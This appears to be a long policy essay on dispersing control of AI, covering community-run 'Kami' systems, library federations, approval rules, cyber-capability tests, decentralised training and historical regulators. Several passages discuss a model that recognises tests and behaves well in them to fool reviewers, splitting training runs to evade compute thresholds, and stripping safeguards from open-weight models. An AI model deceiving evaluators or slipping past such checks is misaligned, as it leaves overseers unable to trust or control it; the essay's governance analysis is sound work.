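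Civic AI, the website of Tang and Green's project, sets out the limits. A community caps the Kami's computing power, its reach and how long it may keep data. A Kami that exceeds a cap pauses for review, and it cannot take on a new kind of work without fresh authority and local consent. Outside infrastructure checks the caps, so nobody has to rely on the Kami's own reports. The Kami has an end date because people often forget to switch off software they no longer need. Twice a year, the community would practise handing the Kami's work to a successor.

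The website gives the example of a system that helps people after a flood. Its licence covers relief work for six weeks, and it keeps personal data for 90 days unless people agree to a transfer. When a housing problem crosses the local boundary, it passes the problem to a regional system under a treaty that covers data formats, safety alerts and appeals. In the sixth week it hands its maps and records to the housing office and shuts down.

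These limits belong to the last of six design principles. The first five adapt the work of Joan Tronto, a political theorist who divides care into phases that begin with noticing a need and end with caring with others.

| Principle | Question it asks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | What do the people closest to a problem see that institutions miss? | The institution listens to them before it builds anything |
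| Responsibility | Who answers for a failure? | A contract names someone, sets deadlines and holds money in escrow for compensation |
| Competence | Does the system work in practice? | The software records how it reached its answers and stops automatically when something goes wrong |
| Responsiveness | Can people who are harmed force a repair? | The community writes its own tests, and a failed test pauses the system |
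| Solidarity | Can people cooperate, and can they leave? | Open standards let users take their data to another system |
| Symbiosis | Will the system stay local and temporary? | Caps, an end date and a plan for handing over the work |

A community would deliberate slowly about the limits on its Kami, which could then act at full speed within them without a vote on every action. Civic AI compares this arrangement to a constitution. Low-risk community projects could use mutual insurance instead of escrow, which many small groups could not afford.

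### Stanger's federation of libraries

Stanger turns the idea into a plan for American institutions, built on four promises:

- Tiering: users would prove who and where they are before they could use the most dangerous capabilities, and everything else would stay open.
- Privacy: operators could prove what software their machines were running without being able to read what users did on them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute already offers this kind of proof to consumers.
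- Federation: local stewards would run the units and connect them through open protocols.
- Portability: users could take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

She considers portability the most important of the four promises, because people who can leave do not have to trust the other three. Universities would give the libraries technical help but would not govern the network, because many universities depend on frontier laboratories for computing power and research credits.

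The first two promises conflict. An identity check keeps out anonymous strangers, but an operator who cannot see what users are doing will not notice when a verified user asks for help with a pathogen. Automatic filters could block some of these requests without showing them to anyone. Tiering matters mainly for frontier models, because most libraries' systems would have few dangerous capabilities to restrict. A library could not impose tiering on a frontier model without a law or the developer's consent.

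In Stanger's example, a Kami belongs to a county historical society, which has trained it on a century of deeds, land surveys, newspapers and oral histories. A resident looking for her grandmother's farm asks it questions at a library terminal. Each answer cites the box and folder that hold the source, so she can check it. She notices a photograph with the wrong date, and her correction goes into the society's archive for later visitors. If she is mistaken, the society can use a record of changes to reverse her correction. The society retires the Kami after three years unless its board votes to renew it, and the original records stay in the archive either way.

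A founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. The software can run on a laptop, so most of the money would presumably go on staff, digitisation and shared infrastructure. Stanger offers her full calculation only on request.

The complete network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or $10 billion to $15 billion a year. That is 1.4% to 2.1% of the estimated $700 billion the industry will spend on infrastructure this year, so her figure of "about 2 percent" fits the upper estimate. The plan is small beside what the companies spend, but that doesn't necessarily make it affordable, because the companies would not be paying for it. Philanthropists could fund the first stage, but the second would need public money and would have to compete for it with everything else that libraries and local governments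 do.

### The evidence from Taiwan

Stanger writes that these practices "already run at state scale in Taiwan". Her main example is a citizens' assembly on AI and false information, which tested a way of making rules for platforms. The participants did not run an AI system of their own, and neither did those in her American example, in which nearly 8,000 residents of Warren County, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the county's future. Both cases support the claim that ordinary people can deliberate about difficult questions, but neither shows that a library could run a useful Kami.

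Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* records that 447 citizens met online on March 23, 2024. They spent an afternoon in groups of about ten and questioned a panel of experts. AI tools transcribed the discussions. The organisers had sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies (under 1%). They then selected people to match the population by age, sex and region.

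The sample was less representative in other ways. According to *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 88% of participants had at least a college degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwanese employees. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields.

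Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) notes that 436 people completed surveys both before and after the discussions. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, the largest reported drop, though 55.6% still supported it afterwards. Stanger takes the drop as a sign that people had weighed the trade-offs.

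Opinion on most other proposals changed much less. Support for having platforms detect AI-generated content rose by 2.6 points to 89%, and support for heavy fines fell by 4.4 points to 85.5%. Most participants therefore already wanted strict rules before they deliberated. Most also avoided a main choice, which was whether platforms or the government should bear the primary responsibility for accurate information. About 85% said platforms should and 86% said the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both.

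Legislation followed quickly. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on May 9, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Global Compliance News' *Taiwan new anti-fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* (2024) reports that the resulting act came into force on July 31. It required platforms to verify their advertisers, and detailed verification rules took effect on November 30. The draft also required advertisers to disclose deepfakes of real people, which the ministry said met public expectations.

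The idea of verifying advertisers predated the assembly, though the assembly may have sped up this law and built political support for it. Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). The ministry's published survey results do not include a question about advertisers' identities.

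In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang said that scam advertisements impersonating real people had fallen by 94% within a year "because we gave people a voice". The ministry gave Reuters the same figure, along with a 96% fall in advertisements for investment scams, but credited stricter regulation. Internal Meta documents support the ministry's explanation. Regulators had told the company it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement it ran, and its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan. Meta then hurried to comply. The threat of fines changed the company's behaviour, though deliberation may have helped to make that threat politically possible.

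The new rules' effect on fraud is also uncertain. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan had also introduced other measures, including an AI system that scanned advertisements. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* credits a new platform for public reports with helping officials remove more than 180,000 items. Fraud fell less than scam advertisements did. According to the Taipei Times (2025), reported cases dropped from an average of 19,000 a month in 2024 to 15,000 in July 2025, although investment scams fell by about half.

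Scammers are still trying to advertise on Taiwanese social media. Tang overstated the progress in claiming, in a piece published by the AI Now Institute, that it no longer had any deepfake advertisements. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, from the Taiwanese ministry, reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. Meta may have removed many of these before anyone saw them.

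When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the advertisements more often to users in other countries, and its staff noted that this moved the harm there too. A federation of communities would face the same problem if each community protected only itself. Its members would need to adopt similar rules at about the same time, or persuade their national governments to do so.

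### Dependence on the companies that make the models

A community can own a Kami even if it can't build the model inside it. Tang first used Meta's Llama and later a model OpenAI had published. Because the weights are on Tang's laptop, neither company can read the conversations or switch the model off. A government order like the one that cut off Anthropic's customers in June would not affect a copy that a library already had. Tang now combines several models, which makes any single supplier easier to replace.

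A community that wants a better model depends on outside developers again. Few libraries could train a competitive model, so they would have to wait for a company or a foreign laboratory to publish one. If developers stopped publishing their stronger models, every Kami would fall further behind the commercial systems, and its users might leave. People without a suitable laptop would be even more dependent. Tang would let them use a company's online model if the company promised to keep no data, but the company could withdraw that service at any time.

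Local ownership may also produce less variety than it appears to. Civic AI compares a world of many Kamis to an ecosystem with no single point of failure. But if 5,000 libraries built theirs on the same published model, all of them could inherit the same bias or hidden flaw, and different archives and local rules would not remove it. The federation could reduce this risk by having its members use several unrelated models, although each extra model would need its own tests.

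### What happens when someone builds a stronger system

The caps and end dates bind only the communities that accept them. Tang argues that small models made for tasks such as improving Hakka or Taiwanese are unlikely to learn by accident how to make a virus. That is plausible, but a company elsewhere could still build a model with that ability.

When Tang presented the design to an online forum in 2025, several readers raised this objection. One argued that limited systems are not stable, for much the same reason that the most influential people tend to be the most ambitious. If even one group of AI systems pursued its aims without limits, the reader said, it would gain a huge advantage over those that had agreed to stay small. Another predicted that systems trained to be modest would eventually pursue goals relentlessly anyway, or lose out to systems that did.

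Tang accepted that this would happen in a world where attack is easier than defence. Tang's answer is to build up defences until cooperation becomes the strategy that survives. The argument therefore depends on whether technology favours attack or defence, which communities can influence only slightly. If a single powerful system can overwhelm thousands of modest ones, good local government will not protect them. The Taiwanese evidence does not show whether competition among many models can contain a dangerous one, which is a separate dispute.

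Another reader objected that the design seems to assume AI systems already do what their users intend. Tang replied that making a single system loyal to the people it serves is one problem, and stopping many loyal systems from drawing those people into conflict is another. The six principles address the second. *Civic AI*, the project account from the university's Institute for Ethics in AI, likewise presents them as an addition to existing alignment work. The federation would therefore have to rely on others to solve the first problem for the models it borrowed.

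Civic AI similarly concedes that its design offers "partial protection" but no guarantee if someone builds an unlimited superintelligence. One supporter in the online discussion thought even partial protection was valuable, because limited systems are less likely to go wrong themselves and could help society coordinate against a reckless race.

### Rules above the communities

Another of Tang's critics thought the weak point was enforcement. The critic argued that if nobody above the communities can punish a system that breaks the rules, small violations will accumulate until the worst offenders dominate. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* uses the history of political thought to reach a related conclusion. It criticises groups that want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the affected communities, and traces their ideas to anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph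 Proudhon.

The essay argues that voluntary agreement cannot sustain such a system. Someone has to pay for the computers, set technical standards, and settle disputes over data, and communities lack the money and legal authority to do so. It is also often unclear who belongs to the community. Those who attend meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals, so a small group can easily take over. For example, the historical society board that renews a Kami may not represent the families whose records the system uses. Choosing members by lottery would help, though the response to Taiwan's text messages suggests that most people would decline.

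Cosmos Institute would divide authority under a constitution, so that no state, company or community had complete control over any part of life. It borrows an example from Elinor Ostrom, whose work on shared resources also inspired the networks of evaluators. In eastern Spain, local farmers' associations share out the water in each canal. For at least five centuries, a tribunal has met every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral to resolve disputes between them. The farmers run their own canals under common, enforceable rules.

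Professional bodies would govern the use of AI in their own fields, because practitioners such as oncologists learn things from using cancer software that a central regulator could not know. States would handle the security of frontier models' weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, acting together where necessary.

Tang and Green's design is less vulnerable to this criticism than the proposals that Cosmos Institute criticises. It includes treaties, appeals and a floor of basic rights, and it treats existing bodies such as unions and churches as the main actors. But Civic AI admits that it has not settled who draws the boundaries of a community or who may take a problem to a higher level. A reader of Tang's proposal gave the extreme example of a community whose AI had persuaded its members to accept terrible cruelty. Could other communities intervene, and if so, what would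 stop a cruel community from claiming the same right? A federation would need a court or council to answer such questions, and its members would have to give that body some power over them.

Cosmos Institute acknowledges that even with a good constitution for the users of AI, a few companies would still produce the frontier models. But the constitution could give those companies more people to satisfy. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that relied on an unsafe tool, and an insurer could charge those practices more. A library with a working Kami could turn down a company's terms, provided the Kami was good enough that readers did not use the company's model at home instead.

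## Can dispersed control contain dangerous capabilities?

Thousands of modest AI systems may not be able to stop one powerful, unrestricted system, and every design that disperses control faces some version of this problem. If many organisations can build or release advanced AI, one of them may release a model that helps people break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Supporters of dispersal reply that everyone else could use their own capable models for defence.

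### The case for many models

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science-fiction author, defends this view in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He favours "plural AI", a world in which many developers compete and almost everyone can use powerful models. In an earlier essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, he contrasts this with a "singleton", a single extremely powerful AI that its makers must design almost perfectly. A plural world could tolerate more mistakes, because people and systems could check one another and recover.

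Naam thinks broad access is the best way to help defenders secure their own sites. He considers several competing closed laboratories much less risky than one, because competition makes a monopoly less likely. He thinks open-weight models add to this protection. He would also like developers to use their AIs to check each other's. He accepts that people will misuse open models, but says that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism.

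Naam would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This test is clear but demanding. A model that helped a terrorist start a pandemic might kill a hundred million people without meeting it, since the model would not have acted by itself and humanity would survive. Proof might also come too late, after a developer had published the weights. Someone who shares Naam's fear of concentrated power could still want to restrict particular capabilities well before a model meets this test.

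His preference for several laboratories over one is also easier to defend than his preference for open weights. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June for other reasons, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several developers have models with the same dangerous capability, and each honestly tries to judge whether releasing its model would do more good than harm. Their estimates will differ because the evidence is incomplete. If each developer acts on its own estimate, the capability becomes public as soon as the most optimistic one decides to release. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win.

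Commercial rivalry worsens the unilateralist's curse, but the curse can occur without it. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one and releasing it. With 14 developers, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is about 51%. With 50, it is about 92%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people who can each act alone give weight to one another's judgement. For example, a developer that favoured release would hold back if most of its peers had seen the same evidence and disagreed. The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any one developer can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides, and a useful model may never be released.

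Naam could answer that one bad release matters less when everyone else can respond to it. That would weaken the curse, which is most serious when nobody can undo the harm.

### How many approvals to require

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz made the trade-off between these errors precise in a 1986 model of how organisations choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve it, so a project rejected by one can go to another. The polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz later extended the model to committees that need a set number of votes.

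Suppose five independent bodies review a new AI model. Each wrongly refuses a safe model 30% of the time and wrongly passes a dangerous one 5% of the time. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If one approval is enough, a safe model is blocked only if all five bodies refuse it, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or 0.24%. But a dangerous model gets through if at least one body passes it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%.

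| Rule | Chance of refusing a safe model | Chance of passing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 0.24% | 22.6% |
| Any two of five | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| A majority of five | 16.3% | 0.12% |
| All five | 83.2% | 0.00003% |

Requiring approval from a majority of five bodies, or from any two of the five, results in fewer dangerous models being approved and fewer safe ones being blocked than leaving the decision to a single body. Dispersing approval can therefore make a system both safer and more permissive than central control, provided that no single approval is enough. Letting any one body approve a model produces the unilateralist's curse, while requiring all five to approve would block most of the safe models.

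The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, so there are nine safe models for each dangerous one. Requiring three approvals instead of two blocks another 13.2% of safe models and another 2.1% of dangerous ones. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if passing a dangerous model is about 56 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Requiring four approvals becomes best when it is about 2,500 times as bad, and requiring unanimity when it is about 109,000 times as bad.

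That last figure would be far too high for a flaw that a developer could repair next week, but it could be too low for a model that might cause human extinction. Naam and his critics could therefore agree about how often reviewers make mistakes and still want different rules, because they disagree about the worst a model could do.

A majority rule for releases would not limit the number of developers. The current American system is closer to a polyarchy, because each company usually approves its own models and an attacker needs only one company to make a mistake.

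### When approvers make the same mistakes

If the five bodies always reached the same verdict, they would be no more reliable than one, whatever the voting rule, and the gains in the table would disappear. Suppose instead that half the time they all rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, with a single body's error rates, and otherwise judge independently. A majority would then pass 2.6% of dangerous models, about 22 times as many as if the bodies always judged independently, and refuse 23.2% of safe ones. Requiring unanimity would only lower the share of dangerous models passed to 2.5%, and adding more bodies of the same kind could not lower it further.

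Two fully independent bodies that both had to agree would do better than this unanimous panel of five. They would pass 0.25% of dangerous models and refuse 51% of safe ones, compared with 56.6% of safe ones for the panel. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on different methods and sources of evidence before adding more reviewers.

Different reviewers of an AI model can all make the same mistake. They may all depend on the developer's account of how it trained the model, or use the same testing software, as several national institutes do. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could deceive every reviewer. Naam hopes that AIs will check one another, but competing models often learn from much the same data and may also miss the same fault.

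### What the December cyber tests show

On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a sharp rise in models' ability to attack computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test measures whether a model can find and exploit a route through such a network on its own.

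*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated network used in the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra breached it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours, a fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour before in its simulated networks.

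As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The December test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The security firm Irregular's more cautious *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evading detection, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so an alert security team might have noticed it.

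AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warns that its results do not reflect public use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in the company's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can also monitor and restrict risky accounts. These imperfect protections exist only because OpenAI controls the machines that run the model.

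Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so AISI's results give a fair idea of what an equally capable open-weight model would offer anyone who could afford to run it. The Blueprint for a partnership of bridge powers put the best open-weight models about three months behind the leading closed ones in some abilities and more than six months behind overall. If the same gaps apply to cyberattacks, an open-weight model as capable as the one AISI tested in November could appear between February and May 2027, or somewhat later.

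Companies can use this lag to give defenders early access and repair the most serious flaws. But closed laboratories cannot extend it by being careful if open-weight developers keep catching up. An American rule requiring approval from a majority of five approvers would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

### Whether broad access helps defenders

AI has helped defenders find flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its kernel in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, which is roughly what Naam would hope for.

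Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running software designed for testing companies' defences on cheap, capable open models or through illegal resellers of access to AI services. Open-weight models were therefore part of the problem, but restricting them would not have stopped the illegal resellers.

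The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good basic security could have prevented nearly all the incidents. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though that may change. This supports Naam's emphasis on resilience but not his emphasis on access. A frontier model can warn an organisation that an old password is exposed, but the warning helps only if somebody changes the password.

Attackers can also use the same model more freely than defenders. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon explains that an attack gives a clear signal when it works, so an automated system can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders often get no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business they are protecting, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon thinks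 defenders can start with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats, but he considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on.

After AISI published its December results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for every organisation. The British evidence suggests that, for the next year or so, publishing the most capable models would help attackers more than defenders. The balance may shift back towards defenders once they have repaired the flaws AI can easily find.

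Biology is a harder case for Naam. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas making, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months even when everything goes well. If everyone had a model that could design both pathogens and treatments, attackers and defenders still would not be able to act equally fast. Even if broad access improved computer security, that would not show that developers should release dangerous biological capabilities.

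### Training without a single data centre

Most plans for controlling AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large, visible data centres. New training methods have begun to weaken this assumption. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors supply their own chips and no central body coordinates the work.

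Both can use a technique in which each group of chips trains its own copy of a model on different data, and the groups periodically combine the results. Newer methods often reduce communication between groups by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough for some training runs. By July 2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. One of these, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its copies only once every 38 minutes. The models performed worse than others of similar size, though the start-ups were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

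A frontier model is far larger than one with 10 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training the smaller model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,700 of Thomas's threshold for a frontier developer. Volunteers have assembled much more computing power for other purposes. Folding@Home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first such network to pass 10^18 operations a second. At 40% efficiency, a network of that speed would take about eight years to reach Thomas's 10^26 operations, but about 29 days to reach the 10^24 cap in the MAGIC proposal. These estimates are optimistic because, as Kryś and colleagues warn, training AI is very different work from simulating proteins.

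Volunteers could more easily improve a published model than train one from scratch, since this later stage of training works well over slow connections. A group that could never afford to train a frontier model might strengthen an open-weight one or remove its safeguards. Running a large model for many users still requires specialised chips, which usually sit in data centres that a government can find. If volunteers could run models across a network with no central operator, governments might lose that point of control too.

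A company could also use these methods to avoid oversight. It might divide a training run of 10^26 operations among 20 cloud providers, so that each handled only 5 × 10^24, below the threshold. The providers might detect this by comparing who their customers were and how much data passed between them, but competing companies rarely share such information.

Computing power still matters, because the new methods reduce the communication between chips but not the number of calculations. Large companies can adopt the same methods and have far more chips, so Kryś and colleagues expected them to keep their lead and export controls to remain useful. Decentralised training therefore threatens a permanent ban more than it threatens a policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of general use for a year or two.

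### Requiring several parties to authorise AI

A rule that three of five bodies must approve a training run is not much use if the developer can ignore it. Cryptography offers a way to build the rule into the machines. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key into five shares so that any three can reconstruct it, while any two reveal nothing about it. Related methods let three of five holders sign a document jointly without assembling the whole key. The Internet's domain name system already uses a similar safeguard, in which ICANN needs at least three of seven designated people to unlock the devices that hold its master key.

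Before a training run, the developer would tell all five bodies which chips it planned to use, how many operations it needed and what safety measures it had taken. Each body that approved would sign the plan. A secure component in every chip would check for three valid signatures and then allow a limited amount of work, perhaps 10^25 operations. The developer would need new signatures to continue, so the bodies could stop the run by declining to sign again.

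The bodies could control the use of a finished model by holding shares of the key to its encrypted weights. A data centre's chips would prove which software they were running, and three bodies would then release their shares to those chips. The chips would decrypt the weights only inside protected memory.

MacAskill's international project would work this way, requiring six of its nine founding states to unlock the model. If each founder had the error rates in the earlier example and judged independently, the group would wrongly refuse 27% of safe models and approve only about one dangerous model in 870,000. But five of the nine already share intelligence, so their mistakes would probably not be independent.

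Some parts of such a system are much more mature than others:

- Secret sharing and joint signatures are ready to use, and organisations already protect valuable keys with them. Shamir's method does not depend on any unproven assumption about which mathematical problems are hard, though digital signatures do.
- Some AI chips on the market can encrypt data while they work and prove which software they are running. But researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly defeated protections of this kind, and a government that hosts a data centre can easily get physical access.
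- Chips that refuse to carry out a large training run without several parties' signatures remain at the stage of proposals and early research. Even if manufacturers began selling them soon, the millions of AI chips already in use would lack this feature.
- Cryptographers can also keep a model encrypted or divided even while it runs, so that no machine ever holds the complete weights. The extra work makes this far too slow for frontier models.

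A company could start introducing joint authorisation now with ordinary access controls. The developer, the data-centre operator and an outside overseer could each hold a credential, with two of the three needed to start a large training run or copy the weights. This would stop a reckless executive or a single dishonest employee, but not a government that had seized the building.

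## Do expert gatekeepers slow progress or serve insiders?

If several bodies must approve a model before a developer can train or release it, the people on those bodies decide how soon everyone else gets useful AI. Critics expect them to fail in one of two ways. They may be captured, so that their rules come to favour established firms, or they may be too cautious, refusing or delaying things whose benefits outweigh the dangers. Excess caution often hurts established firms too, so a regulator that the whole industry complains about may be slow but is probably not captured. Both failures can happen at once, because a slow and expensive review keeps out small firms.

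AI gatekeepers are too new to have much of a record. Gatekeepers in finance, nuclear power, medicine and genetics have worked for decades, and economists and historians have measured some of what they did.

### Securities dealers who policed themselves

American stock exchanges largely governed themselves under a 1934 law, while the SEC held powers in reserve. Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, compared those powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped never to use. Congress soon extended the approach to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. Their association, the NASD, later became FINRA.

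Self-government let members keep their prices high. Until 1975 the New York Stock Exchange set minimum commissions, so its brokers could not undercut one another. The NASD's dealers kept prices up less openly. A dealer profits from the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells a share, and in the early 1990s those prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more.

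That May, after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen immediately began quoting odd eighths, and the gap between their buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. The sudden change makes it less likely that they had avoided odd eighths because they preferred rounder numbers. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police its own dealers.

By then Congress had already moved much of the power to the SEC. A 1975 law required federal approval or review of more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions, and let the SEC change their rules or write its own. Capture was only one reason for the shift. Brokers' back offices had failed to keep up with heavy trading in the late 1960s, and courts have long insisted that government keep control of private bodies that can punish people. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably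 could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

Frazier expects an AI version of FINRA to slow down in the same way, accumulating federal approvals and appeals until it is no faster than an agency. He would instead charter several specialised evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the field, and leave the power to block a release with government. However, a general-purpose model might have to satisfy the cyber evaluator, the biology evaluator and several others, any of which could delay it.

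### Nuclear licensing and the cost of reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics accused it of going easy on the industry. Congress split it up in 1974. The new licensing body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), soon gained a reputation for being too strict. It has an incentive to be overcautious, because it gets blamed for accidents but not for power stations that are never built.

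After the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules and made builders redo finished work. American reactors still under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, even without counting interest, according to a 2016 history of reactor costs by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus.

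But costs were already climbing steeply before 1979. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising labour, rather than to reactor hardware. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy the regulator, so their result does not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings.

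In 2012, about four years after the application, the NRC approved construction and operation together for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. This removed the old risk that a finished plant might be denied an operating licence. The first reactor still took another 11 years, and the project's cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. In South Korea, where one utility repeatedly built similar reactors, costs gradually fell, although critics of the 2016 study object that no independent auditor had checked the Korean figures.

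Regulation therefore made American reactors more expensive, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause of their high cost. Nuclear power also saves lives by replacing fossil fuels that pollute the air. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide. A reactor that was never built because of excessive caution would have saved some lives too, but for most of its history the NRC had little reason to count them. In 2024 Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

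### Drug approval

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world. Few were American, because one FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

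The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he saw little sign that the lost drugs were mainly useless. But the decline had begun before the law changed, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not adopt the same rule. The British decline was smaller, which suggests the law caused part of the American decline.

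A second reform, in 1992, sped up drug reviews. Companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at 56,000 years at most, which is 40% of their lowest estimate of the benefit.

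Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers sometimes hurried. The FDA disputed their data. The fees also raise concerns about capture, because they make the agency depend on the industry's money. However, a company pays whether or not its drug is approved, so the fees don't directly reward the agency for approving it.

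How cautious the agency should be depends on the disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a treatment that does nothing. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones, and concluded that this limit is far too strict for the deadliest illnesses that lack good treatments and too loose for some milder ones.

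### The recombinant-DNA committee

In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that spliced DNA from one organism into another, because nobody knew whether altered bacteria could spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, set up an advisory committee that autumn. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

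The rules did cause delays. The journalist Stephen Hall describes in *Invisible Frontiers* how a Harvard team working on the human insulin gene had to travel to a military laboratory in England in 1978 to find strict enough containment. The start-up Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals, and beat the Harvard team.

Meanwhile, researchers tested the original fear. One team put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH exempted about a third of experiments in its first major revision, at the end of 1978, and most of the others over the next few years, without needing a new law.

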